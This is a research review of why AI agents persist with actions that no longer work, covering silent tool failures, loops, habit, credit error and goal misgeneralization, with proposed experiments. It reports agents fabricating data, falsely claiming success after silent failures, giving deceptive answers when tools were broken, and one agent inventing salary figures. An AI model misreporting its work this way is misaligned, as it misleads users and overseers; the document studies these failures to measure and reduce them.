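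The figures don't show that retrying makes an agent more honest. Fabrication was most common in runs with partial data. Such data arrive without a visible error, so repeated requests for them did not count as retries, and these runs fell into the low-retry group almost by definition. Among runs with denied access or a required login, the rate of fabrication was between 11 and 15 per cent however often the agent retried. An agent that got stuck and never answered also counted as an honest failure. The agents that retried most had read an error message each time, so an agent that repeats a useless call may still have noticed that it failed. An experimenter who counts repeated actions as a sign of insensitivity could misclassify such agents.

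Always retrying helps only when a fault is temporary. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, one comparison method sent every request twice and used the second reply. When a fault affected only the first call to a tool, agents using this method completed 60.4 per cent of tasks, more than with the paper's own method. When the fault was permanent, the method did not change the number of wrong answers. It also repeated bookings, payments or messages that had already gone through, on average 2.36 times per run. As with the button, whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how likely the fault is to clear and on the penalty for trying.

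### Calls that return success and do nothing

*RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one that studied useless web searches, is the closest test of an action without effect. It uses a naturally occurring fault. Many commands ask for confirmation before they act, but in seven of the eight harnesses examined, including Claude Code and Codex, commands run without a terminal get no reply. Some commands treat the missing reply as a no, do nothing, and exit with status 0, which normally means success. Of 156 commands that ask for confirmation, 18 did this, including one that should have deleted some files but left them all in place.

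The researchers built pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the necessary command displayed a question. Five models each attempted 15 of these pairs three times. In the 225 runs with a question, the agents completed the task in 153 and falsely claimed success in 34. The report also gives results without a question for one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It completed all 45 of those runs but only 33 of 45 with a question, so the question caused its failures, rather than the difficulty of the task.

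Only seven of the 15 tasks match the third kind of fault exactly. In the other eight, the unanswered command went ahead with a forbidden action, returned an error or hung. Even if all 34 false claims came from the seven matching tasks, the agents made false claims in at most a third of the 105 runs of those tasks. The agents may have had some help noticing the fault, because a command sometimes prints its question, and an attentive agent could work out that nobody answered it.

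Yang and colleagues then changed the harness so that the command waited for an answer and the agent received a report of what it was waiting for. False claims fell from 34 to 9. When the harness interrupted the waiting command in the same way but told the agent only that the command had been interrupted, there were 20 false claims. The models could therefore respond to the problem when they could see it. But the fix made the silent failure visible, so it does not show that the models became better at detecting silent failures.

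In one condition of *AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026), the tool that failed silently was a verification tool. Agents had to create an issue and a report on GitLab, a platform for software projects, and then run the tool, which returned a pass without checking anything. The requirements included a genuine verification, so GPT-4o mini met them all in only 1 of 24 runs, compared with 22 of 24 when the tool worked. When the harness responded to an unfinished run with a neutral message offering one more turn, the figure with the faulty tool rose to 23 of 24. The message did not mention the false pass, though the agent could have inferred from its timing that something was missing.

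However, GPT-4o mini had no evidence of a problem. The pass looked real and happened to be correct, since the issue and the report were correct in all 24 runs. The result shows that the model did not repeat a check that had apparently succeeded, which is usually sensible.

The two experiments measured what agents claimed or whether they completed the task, but not whether agents kept using a tool after it had silently stopped working. Some false claims may also be unrelated to broken tools. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes agents that read data in simulated phone apps without changing anything, then declared the task complete.

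An agent or its harness can detect that a tool call had no effect by separately checking whether the intended change occurred. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes such a check after every action, with three possible outcomes: the change is present, it is absent, or it is too early to tell. The third outcome is necessary because some systems take time to show a change, and an agent that checks too soon might repeat an action that worked.

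### Agents that know and answer anyway

An agent that notices a fault may not act on it. In the silent-API study, seven open models had to count how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. In the faulty runs, the catalogue might ignore one condition and return a number that was too high. The fault was permanent, and no single reply contained any sign of it. The models gave a wrong count in 74.0 per cent of these runs.

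The harness could detect the fault by running further queries. Suppose 250 samples passed quality control, and 100 of them came from tumours. If the catalogue ignores the tumour condition, it returns 250 both for passing samples that came from tumours and for passing samples that did not. The two counts should add up to 250 but add up to 500, so at least one must be wrong.

Warning the models that a count had failed this test hardly helped, and 70.1 per cent of their answers were still wrong. The warning did affect their responses, since their average stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40 per cent of the wrong answers mentioned it. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", wrong answers fell to 18.2 per cent, though the figure for individual models ranged from 0 to 59 per cent. Allowing that answer without the warning made no difference.

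This resembles the people with OCD who said that pressing made no difference but kept pressing. The models' reason for answering seems simpler: the task asked for a number. An experimenter who saw only the answers might conclude that the models had missed the fault, even though many had detected it and still treated a number as required.

The same two requirements help explain why only some instructions work. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, telling agents to check each result did not change how often they noticed a fault. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never invent a value. This reduced fabrication after explicit errors but not after partial data, where the agents had not realised anything was missing. Sethi and colleagues made Gemini state, before answering, whether the retrieval had succeeded, and misleading answers fell from 14.10 to 0.87 per cent.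 In their test, the evidence was usually visible in the reply, and the instruction gave the model a way to acknowledge it.

Written reasoning can also help. Kaynar and colleagues' agents fabricated in 17.3 per cent of runs with it and 25.6 per cent without it. Reasoning models showed weaker detection in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, but the two results need not conflict. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* judged agents by what they said just after the faulty reply, while Kaynar and colleagues judged their final answers.

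### Newer models and developers' own tests

Many of the models in these experiments were much less capable than the best models of 2026. The silent-API study also tested three stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, on the catalogue task. The table shows the percentage of counts that were wrong in faulty runs.

| Model | No warning | Warning | Warning, and may answer "cannot be determined" |
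|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open models, average | 74.0 | 70.1 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4 | 11.3 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3 | 53.9 | 35.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0 | 63.2 | 45.1 |

Sol was wrong more often than the other models when it had no warning, but it responded to a warning far more readily. Its high error rate without a warning is weak evidence of insensitivity, because the replies contained no sign of the fault. Sol could have asked the extra questions itself, but it had no obvious reason to. When the researchers instructed the three models to run the test themselves, only 4.5 per cent of their answers on faulty runs were wrong. However, their accuracy on fault-free runs fell from 92.1 to 20.4 per cent, apparently because they refused to answer most questions.

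Developers have published a few tests with disabled tools. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety document published in August 2025, describes training the model on tasks where tools were disabled or returned error codes, and rewarding it for admitting that it could not finish. On questions that required a broken web browser, GPT-5's reasoning model gave a deceptive answer 11 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for its predecessor o3. OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions.

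OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports deception rates of 9.4 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 9.1 per cent for GPT-5.2 on questions where every browser call returned an error. This is a large improvement since o3, but it concerns explicit errors, which other studies found the easiest to notice. Gemini 2.5 Flash never misled the user after an explicit error in Sethi and colleagues' test, but this does not show that it is more honest than GPT-5.2, because OpenAI originally built its tests around situations in which earlier models did especially badly.

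The same update gives another example of a model answering because the task seems to demand it. OpenAI removed the images from questions about images. GPT-5.2 answered as if it had seen them 54 per cent of the time when the answer format was flexible, and 88.8 per cent when the prompt had strict requirements, such as giving only a whole number. For GPT-5.1, both figures were about 34 per cent. OpenAI attributes part of the problem to GPT-5.2 giving priority to the format instructions.

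Some evidence suggests that more recent models recover well when a fault leaves signs. Gupta ran a later experiment whose faults included a request that was never sent and a reply that was lost after the change had been made. GPT-6.1 Sol and a Claude model completed every recoverable case with a known outcome, even without advice, while GPT-4o mini left a quarter of its runs unfinished. The tasks were easy in that the prompt supplied the exact text of the issue and the report, so an agent only had to carry out the steps and find out which had taken effect.

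## Do language-model agents keep repeating actions that change nothing?

An agent gets little evidence of a silent failure. The evidence is much clearer when it clicks a link and sees the same page again, or runs a search twice and gets the same answer. The agent may still have a reason to repeat the action, such as a page that is slow to load, but it can see that the action changed nothing. Most experiments on this behaviour did not remove an effect that an action used to have, so they are not strictly degradation tests. They do show how agents use the evidence that such a test would give them.

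### Ways of counting loops

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied random rewards) defines a loop as a tool call that repeats an earlier call with the same arguments and returns the same observation. A repeated call that returns something new does not count, since checking again is often sensible. In one example, an agent had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for the next unvisited server three times and got the same coordinates each time, because it had not marked that server as visited.

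Other studies define repetition differently. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) counts runs in which an agent alternates between two actions (A, B, A, B). *TIDE* (2026) looks for cycles, in which the environment returns to an earlier state, and counts a single action that changes nothing as a cycle. Its loop ratio is the share of all actions that repeat a cycle immediately after the agent completes it. Safeguards against stuck agents allow more repetition. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) describes one that ends a run when the agent repeats an action more than three times on the same observation. In that study, about a fifth of the two agents' actions were repeats.

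These measures can disagree. An agent that moves back and forth between two grid squares meets Luo and colleagues' definition, even though every step has an effect. In *TIDE*, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a loop ratio of at most 0.2 per cent in five environments, while Chen and colleagues found that the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 21.3 per cent of tasks. The newer model isn't necessarily worse, because Chen and colleagues used different tasks and count a whole task as looping if one call repeats anywhere in it.

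Some weaker models loop often even by the stricter measure. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling through the ice, 63.3 per cent of Mistral-7B's actions were part of repeated cycles. *TIDE*'s figures include exceptions to its conclusion that larger models in a family consistently loop less. When Qwen3 went from 4 to 30 billion parameters, its loop ratio fell from 36.7 to 5.7 per cent on a shopping website but rose from 32.0 to 37.7 per cent in FrozenLake.

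### Noticing that one action had no effect

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents recognise that their last action left the environment unchanged. Some of the test situations came from a simulated software company, where an agent had to message one colleague and then another. When the agent switched to the second colleague's chat, the researchers replaced the next observation with the previous one, as if the switch had failed. They froze the record there and asked each model for the next action. In one task, an agent that missed the failed switch would send one colleague's password to another.

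A second language model read the agent's reasoning and action and gave a score from 0 to 2:

- 2 if the agent recognised that its last action had no effect and adapted
- 1 if it responded suitably, for instance by clicking again, without mentioning the failure
- 0 if it carried on as though the action had worked

The table gives the percentage of situations with each score for eight of the models. Zhang and colleagues report the average score and the share of zeros, which together determine the other two shares. The last column comes from a separate test, in which the record already contained repeated actions and the agent should have tried something else.

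| Model | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Score 0 after repeated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.7 | 21.8 | 20.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.5 | 34.6 | 26.9 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.6 | 10.3 | 37.2 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o | 53.8 | 7.7 | 38.5 | 34.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.8 | 14.3 | 39.0 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.7 | 11.5 | 39.7 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 | 12.8 | 55.1 | 35.1 |
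| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.9 | 7.7 | 56.4 | 43.8 |

All these models are old now, and the best of them still missed an unchanged screen one time in five. The scoring accepts another click as a good response, which a loop detector would count as a fault. Because a first retry is usually reasonable, the last column is a better measure of persistence, and it ranks the models differently. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best at spotting a single failed action but did worse than its predecessor at abandoning a repeated one. This is only weak evidence that the abilities are separate, because the two tests used different tasks.

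Some agents that scored zero may also have noticed the problem. One agent realised it could not reach a colleague and decided to make up salary figures instead, and Zhang and colleagues class its response as a hallucination. On a sample from the whole benchmark, the judge's scores matched human scores only 75.6 per cent of the time.

### Repeating a call with a known answer

Chen and colleagues gave agents 300 tasks from CodeGym, which turns programming problems into puzzles that an agent solves through a series of tool calls. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0 per cent of tasks when it had its full history. Because long tasks can exceed a model's context, harnesses often replace older steps with a summary. Qwen3-8B's loop rate rose to 57.3 per cent when the harness did this for histories longer than 4,096 tokens, but Llama-3.1-8B looped in about 44 per cent of tasks with or without summaries.

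Part of the increase comes from lost records. The researchers took 300 points from these runs and asked for the next action with and without the record of the latest call. Qwen3-8B repeated that call 3.3 per cent of the time with the record and 48.8 per cent without it, so it evidently uses the record when choosing its next action.

Over a whole task, however, having the record was not enough to prevent repetition. When summaries were used, 25.2 per cent of runs repeated a call whose exact text was still in the context. The loop rate was still between 52.0 and 62.7 per cent when the summaries kept a list or trace of past actions, or a warning about them.

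In one control, a repeated call came close to being an action without effect, because the harness refused to run it and returned the earlier result with a warning. The agent still proposed a repeat in 71.3 per cent of tasks, compared with 69.8 per cent when the harness ran every call. Proposed repeats per task fell only from 5.29 to 4.77. Each one used up part of a 30-round budget, so the agent had something to gain by stopping the repeats.

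Runs with loops failed more often than runs without them. For Qwen3-8B, the failure rates were 85 per cent with loops and 68 per cent without. This difference does not show how much harm the loops did, because hard tasks take longer and give an agent more chances to repeat itself.

### What training removed

Chen and colleagues used the loops as training data. When an agent looped and later recovered, they paired the looping call with the first action that broke the loop. They then trained the model to prefer the loop-breaking action in the situation where it had looped, without using any information about task success. After training on 8,000 such pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1 per cent of tasks instead of 57.3 per cent. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for each looping step reduced the rate to 15.0 per cent.

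The two methods are closer than those figures suggest. The researchers also froze 250 runs just before a loop and let each model choose one action. The untrained model repeated the call 15.6 per cent of the time, the model trained on pairs 6.0 per cent and the penalised model 5.6 per cent. The model trained on pairs took fewer steps per task than the penalised one, so it had fewer chances to loop.

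The trained model looped less than the untrained model even at the same stage of a run, so shorter runs do not explain the whole improvement. Between the fifth and ninth steps, for example, the share of steps that were loops fell from 22.3 to 4.1 per cent. But much of what the model learned was to stop. At the frozen points, it ended the task 24.0 per cent of the time, up from 3.6, and chose the recorded recovery about as often as before. Its success rate rose only from 25.1 to 25.9 per cent. Qwen3-32B's success rate rose more, from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent, as its loop rate fell from 38.5 to 12.9.

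Another probe suggests that training did not make the model more responsive to evidence. At 150 points where the untrained model had looped, deleting the record of the earlier call raised the untrained model's repeat rate from 16.5 to 53.3 per cent and the trained model's from 8.3 to 20.7 per cent. The trained model repeated itself less whether or not it could see the earlier call. It also repeated less often when a call had given different answers before and trying again made sense, with the rate falling from 51.7 to 36.1 per cent. An experimenter who measured only the loop rate could mistake a general drop in repetition for greater sensitivity to consequences.

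### A puzzle where false reports helped

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, tested OpenAI's o1 on a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts that block one another in ways the agent has to discover. Trying to move a blocked part changes nothing. The model chose the moves for a robot arm and had 20 moves to free the last part. It solved the puzzle in eight out of ten trials whether it received photographs, photographs with depth, or an exact description of each part's position. It was fastest with plain photographs, which it often misread, and slowest with the exact description.

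To find out whether the misreadings had helped, Zenkri and Brock simulated the puzzle with GPT-4o and sometimes told the model the opposite of what a move had done. With accurate reports, the model succeeded in 23.3 per cent of trials. Its success rate peaked at about 2.85 times that level when 40 per cent of the reports were false, then declined as the share of false reports rose further. If a move is equally likely to work or fail, a report that is wrong 40 per cent of the time provides only 0.03 bits of information about whether the move worked.

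Zenkri and Brock suggest that false reports break up loops. After a failed move, an accurate report shows the model the same state as before, so nothing new prompts a different choice. A false report changes what the model sees and may lead it to choose a different move. They counted a loop when a sequence of three or more moves occurred at least twice in a trial. Loops appeared in about 80 per cent of trials with accurate reports and were about a quarter less common at the 40 per cent noise level. Success was lower where loops were more common (r = −0.69).

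The correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a solved trial ends early and gives a sequence fewer chances to recur. The measure also counts chance repeats. An agent that chose among four parts at random for 20 moves would repeat some sequence of three in roughly four trials out of five. The success rates are better evidence. A model that did better with nearly worthless feedback was probably using accurate feedback poorly, whether or not loops were the reason. Zenkri and Brock call the mechanism plausible rather than established, and point out that both models are out of date.

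### Knowing the better action

An agent in a loop may have failed to work out which action is better, or it may have worked this out and still acted otherwise. Luo and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by examining the internal activity of three open models on two tasks, shopping on a simulated website and crossing a five-by-five grid. In the grid task, the model could see only the neighbouring squares, but the squares it had already seen stayed in the record. Qwen2.5-7B fell into the A, B, A, B pattern on 81.2 per cent of the maps.

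The researchers trained a probe, a weighted sum of the numbers inside the network, to predict the value of each available action. In the grid, the value depended on the length of the shortest path to the goal, given what the agent had seen. On the website, it was the average reward over 40 continuations sampled after clicking a product. They then compared the probe's choice with the model's at points not used to train the probe.

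| Task | Probe right, model wrong | Model right, probe wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 34.2–58.3% | 0.1–1.8% |
| Shopping | 39.8–43.9% | 8.3–12.7% |

In the grid, the probe could identify the best move at almost every point where the model chose badly. It also succeeded when the agent had to detour around an obstacle, so it was not just picking whichever move led straight towards the goal.

A probe can succeed even if the model does not use the information or hold it in the form the probe extracts. The researchers trained the probe on the right answers, so it may have learned to compute a value from facts about the map that the model never combined. They therefore altered the network's activity to see whether its choices changed. Pushing the activity in the direction the probe associated with "better" had little consistent effect on those choices.

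A second method worked more reliably. Luo and colleagues compared the network's activity in matched cases, such as the same map with one square marked free or blocked, and learned how the activity changes when the actions' values change. Adding that change to the activity in the network's later layers shifted the model towards the better action, while random changes of the same size did not do so consistently. The pattern that reveals an action's value therefore differs from the one that most strongly affects the choice.

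When this method was applied during the task, in the direction selected using the probe, Qwen2.5-7B's success rate in the grid rose from 14 to 30 per cent and its loop rate fell from 85 to 64 per cent. On the shopping site, rewards improved for all three models, but loops hardly declined. The experiment shows that the model's activity contained information that could have improved its choices. The evidence about loops is less direct because the comparison covered all kinds of bad choices.

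### Copying, exploring and forgetting

A language model learns to continue text, and text often repeats itself, so a call in the context may become more likely simply because it is there. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. He compared the probability of a call a before the agent had tried it, after a record that it had failed, and after a neutral record that acknowledged the call without saying how it went. The total change splits into two parts:

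$$\log\frac{P(a\mid\text{failed})}{P(a\mid\text{before})}=\log\frac{P(a\mid\text{neutral})}{P(a\mid\text{before})}+\log\frac{P(a\mid\text{failed})}{P(a\mid\text{neutral})}$$

The first term on the right is the effect of having the call in the text, and the second is the effect of learning that it failed. After the failure, the failed call's share of the probability among four candidate calls rose from 0.06 to 0.54. The wording of the call accounted for 83 per cent of the effect. In program repair tasks, the error message pushed the models slightly away from the faulty code, but the code's wording pulled them towards it much more strongly.

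An instruction not to repeat the call did not change this tendency, but replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong reduced it by 76 per cent.

This seems to contradict the results for Qwen3-8B, which became far less likely to make a call right after making it. At the points where it later looped, the rate at which it made the call fell from 73.7 per cent before the call to 4.9 per cent straight afterwards. Qwen3-8B is several times larger than Gumaan's largest model, which may explain some of the difference. The calls also differed, because Gumaan made the failed ones by introducing errors into correct calls, so the models were unlikely to write them in the first place. Copying can make an unlikely call more likely and still be too weak to keep a model repeating a call that appears to be finished.

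Copying appears to affect larger models over longer runs. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that models attend more and more to their own earlier responses as a run goes on, often to the word in the matching position. Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 points across eight environments with its full history and 68.9 when the harness periodically cleared all but the latest round. Attention patterns alone don't show what caused an action, but the gain from clearing the history supports the idea that old responses can hurt performance.

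Forgetting can also increase looping. When Chen and colleagues periodically dropped old rounds on CodeGym, Qwen3-8B's loop rate rose from 29.0 to 37.0 per cent. An agent can use a record of its past actions to check what it has already done, but it can also imitate those actions, and the task determines which matters more. In *TIDE*, access to history generally helped agents on the shopping site, where they need it to keep track of what they have seen, but hurt many of them in FrozenLake, where the current screen shows everything.

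Weak exploration is harder to isolate. If a model always picks its most likely action, it will choose the same action whenever the context is the same. This is why deleting a failed attempt and starting over produced the most repeats in Gumaan's comparison, 2.6 times as many as leaving the failure in view. More randomness does not reliably prevent repetition. When Chen and colleagues made Qwen3-8B's choices more random, its success rate rose to 29.3 per cent, but its loop rate also rose, to 63.3 per cent. False reports in the lockbox may have worked better because they changed the situation the model was responding to.

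*Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) describes earlier work on simple games that found several of these weaknesses together. The models favoured whichever action appeared most often in the context and showed a "knowing-doing gap" between what they could work out and what they did. Reinforcement learning reduced both problems but did not eliminate them.

### How far this resembles a habit

Copying is the closest of these causes to a habit. In Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's model, each performance of an action strengthens it whether or not it brings a reward, and in Gumaan's experiment most of a call's probability came from its having appeared in the text, whatever the result. But a single appearance was enough, whereas a habit in that model needs hundreds of repetitions. The copying effect also depended heavily on the exact wording, and it disappears when the harness clears the context,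 while a rat's habit lasts into the next day's session.

An agent that has lost the record of its earlier calls lacks the evidence it would need to stop repeating them, so its repetition is unlike a habit. Weak exploration resembles a habit only in outward behavior. A model that always picks its most likely action will repeat that action while its context stays unchanged, even if it has never taken the action before.

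The gap between value and choice is more like a habit, because the agent does something other than what its own information favours. But there is no sign that repetition created the gap. If the gap were a habit, it should widen as the agent repeats an action, and Luo and colleagues did not test whether it does.

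## Which tests tell the explanations of persistence apart?

An agent that keeps pressing a button after the link to its reward has broken looks much the same whatever the reason. But the reasons differ in what should make the agent stop, so an experimenter can use those differences to tell them apart. Four explanations have come up already: habit, credit error (the agent credits the press with a reward it never caused), undetected change (the press once caused the reward, and the agent hasn't detected that it no longer does) and indifference (the agent gains nothing by stopping). A fifth is intrinsic value, where the agent has come to value the press, or something the press brings about, for its own sake.

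### When a means becomes an end

An agent that learned to press for reward might come to value the light that goes on when it presses. In *On the origin of the reward function*, Rigoli (2025) calls an outcome an end if an animal values it for itself when deciding what to do, and a means if it is useful only for what it leads to. A rat will press a lever to turn on a light once it has learned that the light precedes food. It may still be treating the light as a means, because it expects food to follow.

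In an experiment that Rigoli describes, Parkinson and colleagues showed rats a cue before giving them sugar water, then made the water unappealing by pairing it with a drug that causes sickness. The rats still pressed a lever to see the cue, so they evidently valued the cue itself. Habit is an unlikely explanation because the lever was new to them. *The amygdala*, a review, describes a version with a second lever that does nothing. If rats prefer the lever that produces the cue, a general liking for pressing levers can't explain it.

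Something similar may have happened in an artificial agent. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to open chests in a maze. Opening a chest used up a key and was the only way to earn a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it was carrying.

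The agent was finding its way to keys through unfamiliar mazes, so it wasn't repeating a fixed sequence of moves. But it couldn't learn that half the keys were now useless, because its weights were frozen and its network had no memory. Its behaviour is therefore consistent both with failing to detect the change and with valuing keys intrinsically. To tell these explanations apart, the experimenter would have to let the agent learn that spare keys open nothing and see whether it still collected them.

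The layout of the maze also affects whether a test can tell the explanations apart. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares an agent that values only chests with one that also values keys. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the two behave roughly the same. With 10 keys and 3 chests, the agent that values keys makes long detours and reaches the chests later.

Language models can also be drawn to useless keys. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to cross a grid that contained a key but no door. It picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When the grid had two equally short routes, it took the one with the key 67.3 per cent of the time. That choice is weak evidence that the model values keys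 intrinsically, because a slight bias of any kind can decide between routes when an agent has no reason to prefer either. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress from its training text, where keys often have that role in games.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an assistant that learns what people want by watching their choices. If someone picks vegetables over ice cream, the assistant has to work out whether they enjoy vegetables or chose them as a means to some other goal. The paper uses a simple example to show that confusing means with ends can lead to highly undesirable outcomes. An assistant that makes this mistake learns the wrong reward function, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent received rewards only for the intended goal and still pursued something else.

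An agent that keeps working when rewards are free may be seeking information rather than enjoying the work. Captive animals of several species will work for food when the same food is available free. *Goats work for food in a contrafreeloading task* gives two explanations, which could both be true: the animals may be gathering information about where food can be found, or succeeding at the task may be rewarding in itself. An agent might likewise press to check whether the link between pressing and reward has returned. Truthfully telling it that the link will never return should reduce pressing done for this reason, but not pressing that the agent values for its own sake.

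### What each explanation predicts

The predictions in this table are inferences from the five explanations and do not come from a published study. The rows on telling the agent and on forced waits assume that each press already carries a small penalty. Without one, an agent that learned that pressing doesn't affect its rewards would still have no reason to stop.

| Test | Habit | Credit error | Undetected change | Indifference | Intrinsic value |
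|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a small cost | Continues | Continues at first | Continues at first | Stops | Continues if the value exceeds the cost |
| Tell the agent the link is broken | Continues | Stops if it believes this | Stops if it believes this | Has already stopped | Continues |
| Force it to wait and see the outcome anyway | Continues | Stops | Stops | Has already stopped | Continues |
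| Switch to omission | Stops slowly | Stops | Stops | Stops | Stops if the lost reward is worth more |
| Train for longer before the change | Persists more | Little effect | Little effect, unless the agent comes to wait less often | No effect | May persist more |
| Ask or probe for P(O given A) and P(O given not A) | Equal | Unequal, and wrong from the start | Unequal, but once right | Equal | Equal |

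The agent's estimate of how pressing affects reward divides the explanations into two groups. If the agent thinks that pressing makes a reward more likely, it has made a credit error or missed a change. If it knows that pressing makes no difference, it may be indifferent, acting from habit, or valuing the press for itself. Adding a small penalty for pressing then identifies indifference, since an indifferent agent should stop once it learns of the penalty.

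Penalties for acting can also correct a false belief indirectly. *Illusions of causality* describes an experiment in which people decided whether to give patients a drug that had no effect on their recovery. Those whose patients always suffered side effects gave the drug less often, so they saw more patients recover without it and believed in it less. An agent with a credit error might stop pressing for the same reason, but only after it had waited often enough to learn that the reward came anyway. An indifferent agent needs no such evidence to stop, so the experimenter should check when pressing declines and whether the agent's estimates changed first.

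Forced waits provide the missing evidence of what happens when the agent doesn't act. According to *Illusions of causality*, people judge the absence of a link accurately when experimenters tell them to act on about half the trials. Observers who saw the same sequence of treatments and recoveries formed the same illusion as the people who chose the treatments. An artificial agent that can learn from observation might therefore learn as much from a record of a copy that waited as from waiting itself. Either way, the waits should last longer than any delay the agent might expect between a press and its reward, or it could credit the reward to an earlier press.

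Omission tests don't separate the explanations well. If pressing now earns a reward 10 per cent of the time, the agent can tell from its own presses that something has changed. Most agents that can learn should stop, including one that values pressing itself a little. The test is more useful when pressing loses the agent only a little reward.

Training length is also a poor test on its own, because a policy-gradient agent with no separate habit system persists longer after more training. A credit error can also grow or shrink with experience. *Illusions of causality* reports a simulation in which a standard learning rule at first linked an action to an unrelated outcome, then gradually unlearned the link. The illusion lasted longest when both the action and the outcome were frequent, as they are for an agent that presses constantly and receives many free rewards.

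### Finding out what the agent expects

An experimenter can ask a language model how likely a reward is if it presses and if it waits. A simpler agent can't answer, but the experimenter may be able to infer what it expects from its behaviour. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows how to work out an agent's model of its environment from its policy and goal. The error in the inferred model gets smaller as the agent performs better or can achieve more complex goals.

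Inferring an agent's beliefs from its behaviour is less useful for detecting habits, because the method assumes that the behaviour serves the agent's goal. If an agent pressed out of habit although it knew that pressing was useless, the experimenter would wrongly infer that it believed pressing worked. The experimenter needs a measure of belief that doesn't depend on the behaviour being explained.

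Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, used probes on the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b to estimate what it believed about its position in a grid, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They also estimated how much it valued each position. They then calculated how much value each chosen action lost, compared with the best action given those beliefs:

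$$R=\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{q}[V(s,a')]-\mathbb{E}_{q}[V(s,a)]$$

Here q is the estimated belief about the current state s, a is the chosen action, and V is the value of the position an action leads to. The same calculation applies to the button. Suppose rewards are free and each press subtracts 0.2 from the reward. An agent that knows this expects 0.9 from waiting and 0.7 from pressing, so R is 0.2 if it presses. If an agent still believes waiting yields only 0.1 and presses, R is zero, because pressing is the best choice given its belief.

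Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In three cases where the model walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked separately. Having the right information was evidently not enough to make it act correctly.

The model's persistence looks like a habit, but repetition during the task can't have caused it, because the model saw only the current grid at each step and had no record of its earlier moves. The behavior of people with OCD who kept pressing while knowing it was useless is similarly hard to interpret. Their correct knowledge rules out a false belief about the link between pressing and its outcome, but we would need more evidence to call the pressing a habit.

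The size of the belief-action gap is also uncertain. Okcu and colleagues estimated the model's values from its choices, so they could have mistaken a strong habit for a preference. After the model had reasoned, these values predicted only 45.2 per cent of its moves in held-out cases. Arghal and colleagues decoded the same model's beliefs in a different way and found that, on average, 57.9 per cent of its wrong moves would have been right if its decoded map of the grid had been accurate. More of the errors may therefore come from wrong beliefs than the gap suggests.

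The part of an agent that estimates value can also conflict with the part that chooses actions. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to run through a video-game level to a coin beside the end wall, then made the wall passable. The agent's value estimates were highest just before the wall, but it went through all 114 times it got there. An experimenter who read only the value estimates would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

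### A worked experiment

Suppose the agent with the button, which earns a reward with probability 0.9 by pressing and 0.1 by waiting, now chooses to wait only once in 1,000 trials. The experimenter makes identical copies of the agent, all of which can continue learning. One copy, the leader, has a working button and presses it on every trial. The others are yoked to the leader, so they are equally likely to get a reward whether they press or wait.

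The yoked copies go through four conditions. Each press carries either no penalty or a penalty of 0.2, and the experimenter either leaves the copy free to choose or forces it to wait on one trial in twenty. The experimenter never forces the leader to wait, because the leader would then usually miss the reward, and its yoked copy would see a wait followed by no reward.

Another set of copies goes through the same four conditions with the button still working. They should keep pressing throughout, because pressing earns an average of at least 0.7 after the penalty for pressing is subtracted, while waiting earns 0.1. If they stop too, the penalty or the interruptions can stop the pressing even when the button works.

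The test lasts 2,000 trials. In the last 200, the experimenter measures how often each yoked copy presses when it is free to choose. The table shows the pattern expected if the original agent would have persisted under free rewards and only one explanation applies. For the last row, each press has an intrinsic value of 0.3.

| Explanation | No cost, no forced waits | Cost only | Forced waits only | Cost and forced waits |
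|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | High | Low | High | Low |
| Undetected change | High | High | Any rate | Low |
| Credit error | High | High | Any rate | Low |
| Habit | High | High | High | Fairly high |
| Intrinsic value | High | High | High | High |

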